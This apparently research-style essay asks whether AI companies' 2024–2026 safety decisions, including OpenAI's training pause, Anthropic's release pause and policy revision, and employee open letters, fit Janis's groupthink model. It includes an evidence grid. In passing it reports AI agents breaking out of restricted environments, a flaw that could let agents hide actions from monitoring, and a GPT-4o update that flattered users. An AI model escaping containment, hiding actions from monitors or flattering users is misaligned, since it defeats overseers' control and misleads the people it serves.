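The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every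 flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what went wrong with the shelved model and keep refining the underlying system, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

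### Anthropic pauses without a pledge

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay.

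Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading AI company would significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like the old one. He may still be right about that. OpenAI's September pause was short, Anthropic's applied to release rather than development, and neither company seems to have acted because a model reached a capability threshold in a published policy. But he had also expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to encourage its competitors. By the autumn, the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace, which presumably made it easier for either of them to pause.

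AI development can speed up even amid calls to slow it down. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as it had the year before. A company can pause general release and still speed up development, since it can keep training models and using them internally.

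### From 13 signatures to 1,100

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Two years earlier, the four OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter had not dared to give their names. The difference suggests that people at these companies can now raise concerns about the speed of development without much fear, at least when many colleagues join them.

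Whether signing the letter counts as dissent depends on how the signatories expected their employers to react. An employee who signs something that the chief executive is known to support takes little risk, and may feel pressure to sign. The letter would be better evidence of independence if most people signed before they knew that their employers would endorse it. It is also easier to say that the whole industry is moving too fast than to tell one's own manager that next week's release should wait. A company could endorse a letter about pace while discouraging objections to its own schedule, much as Johnson's circle tolerated doubters but discounted their objections.

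Anthropic's current policy covers part of this problem. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had used such agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. These provisions help someone who thinks the company has broken its policy more than someone who thinks the policy is too weak.

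### The three episodes side by side

In the grid below, "shown" means that public evidence supports the statement in the row, "contradicted" means that the evidence is against it, and "no public evidence" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true. When present, insulation, promotional leadership, outside threat and suppressed dissent support a diagnosis of groupthink, while the other three count against it.

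| | OpenAI, spring 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Promotional leadership | Shown: leaders set the date before testing (Washington Post) | Shown: the revision's leader had pushed for it for a year (Karnofsky) | No public evidence |
| Methodical procedure | Contradicted: rushed tests (Washington Post), though OpenAI disputes this | Shown: a long process with feedback on drafts (Karnofsky) | Shown for the release: tests against a safety standard (Rai) |
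| Outside threat | Shown: Google's conference (Wall Street Journal) | Shown: competitors and the Pentagon (Futurism) | Shown: public scrutiny after the incidents (Rai) |
| Dissent voiced | Shown: Leike's public statement | Shown: discussion of whether the new goals would work as well (Karnofsky) | No public evidence |
| Dissent suppressed | Shown for people leaving: exit agreements (Vox) | No public evidence | No public evidence |
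| Alternatives considered | No public evidence | Shown: waiting, or invoking the old exception (Karnofsky) | No public evidence |

OpenAI in 2024 comes closest to Janis's description, but the public evidence supports only part of his model. A leader set a date, a rival was about to make an announcement, and testing suffered. However, dissenters spoke up, and no public evidence shows that the people who chose the date were a close group or thought they had no better option.

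The insulation row is blank although all three episodes involved some outsiders. OpenAI had more than 70 external experts probe GPT-4o, METR and Redwood reviewed its systems in 2026, and Karnofsky took private feedback on drafts of the Anthropic policy. But outside testers can find faults without having any say over a launch, and we can't tell from this whether outside advice reached the decision-makers early enough to change their decisions.

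Outside threat is the only factor in the table with the same evidence of its presence in every episode, yet the decisions that followed it differed: a rushed launch, a weakened rule, and two pauses with a cancelled release. Threat-rigidity theory might have led us to expect OpenAI to keep shipping in 2026. But the kind of threat also changed, from the risk of being upstaged in 2024, which was a reason to move quickly, to largely the risk of another embarrassing escape in 2026, which was a reason for caution.

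### Who says AI companies have groupthink?

A limited search found no study that scores an AI developer against Janis's criteria. Critics usually make narrower claims. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an executive who thinks he must build powerful AI first because he is convinced he has the best chance of making it turn out well. This resembles what Janis called belief in the group's inherent morality, but one person can hold such a belief without any pressure to agree.

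Others blame money. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much Karnofsky and Amodei stood to gain when Anthropic sold shares to the public. (Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.) Money may also explain the most striking sign of cohesion at an AI company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. They may have acted from loyalty, but his dismissal also endangered a planned sale of their shares.

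In response to the charge of motivated reasoning, Karnofsky grants that vaguer policies leave more room for it. But he argues that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that don't improve safety, and that they had themselves distorted Anthropic's assessments. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, concedes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company has built a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks it is still inadequate. Neither describes how a particular meeting went.

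### Why outsiders see so little

Nine of the 21 cells in the grid are blank, and most of the others concern events around a decision rather than what people said while making it. Companies announce decisions, and employees sometimes say publicly that they are leaving, but the companies keep their internal discussions confidential, sometimes for ordinary commercial reasons and sometimes for worse reasons.

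The evidence that becomes public is a biased sample. Four of the five filled cells for Anthropic rely on Karnofsky, who wanted the change and wrote his account to defend it. Most of the evidence about OpenAI in 2024 comes from people who lost an argument or spoke to reporters anonymously. An executive who had private doubts and dropped them would appear in neither kind of source, and one who had come to share the group's view might not even remember having had doubts.

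For AI developers, the equivalent of the Bay of Pigs memoranda or the Challenger testimony would be dated drafts, minutes, and each participant's written opinion from before the meeting. A company could have a trusted outsider keep them sealed for a few years, which would protect its secrets and still let someone later check how it made the decision.

OpenAI has once come close to publishing something of this kind. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. The testers voiced their doubts, and the company overruled them for lack of data, much as the managers did before the Challenger launch. Companies have little reason to publish the same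 details about a release that went well, so researchers can't yet check whether testers raise similar doubts before successful launches.
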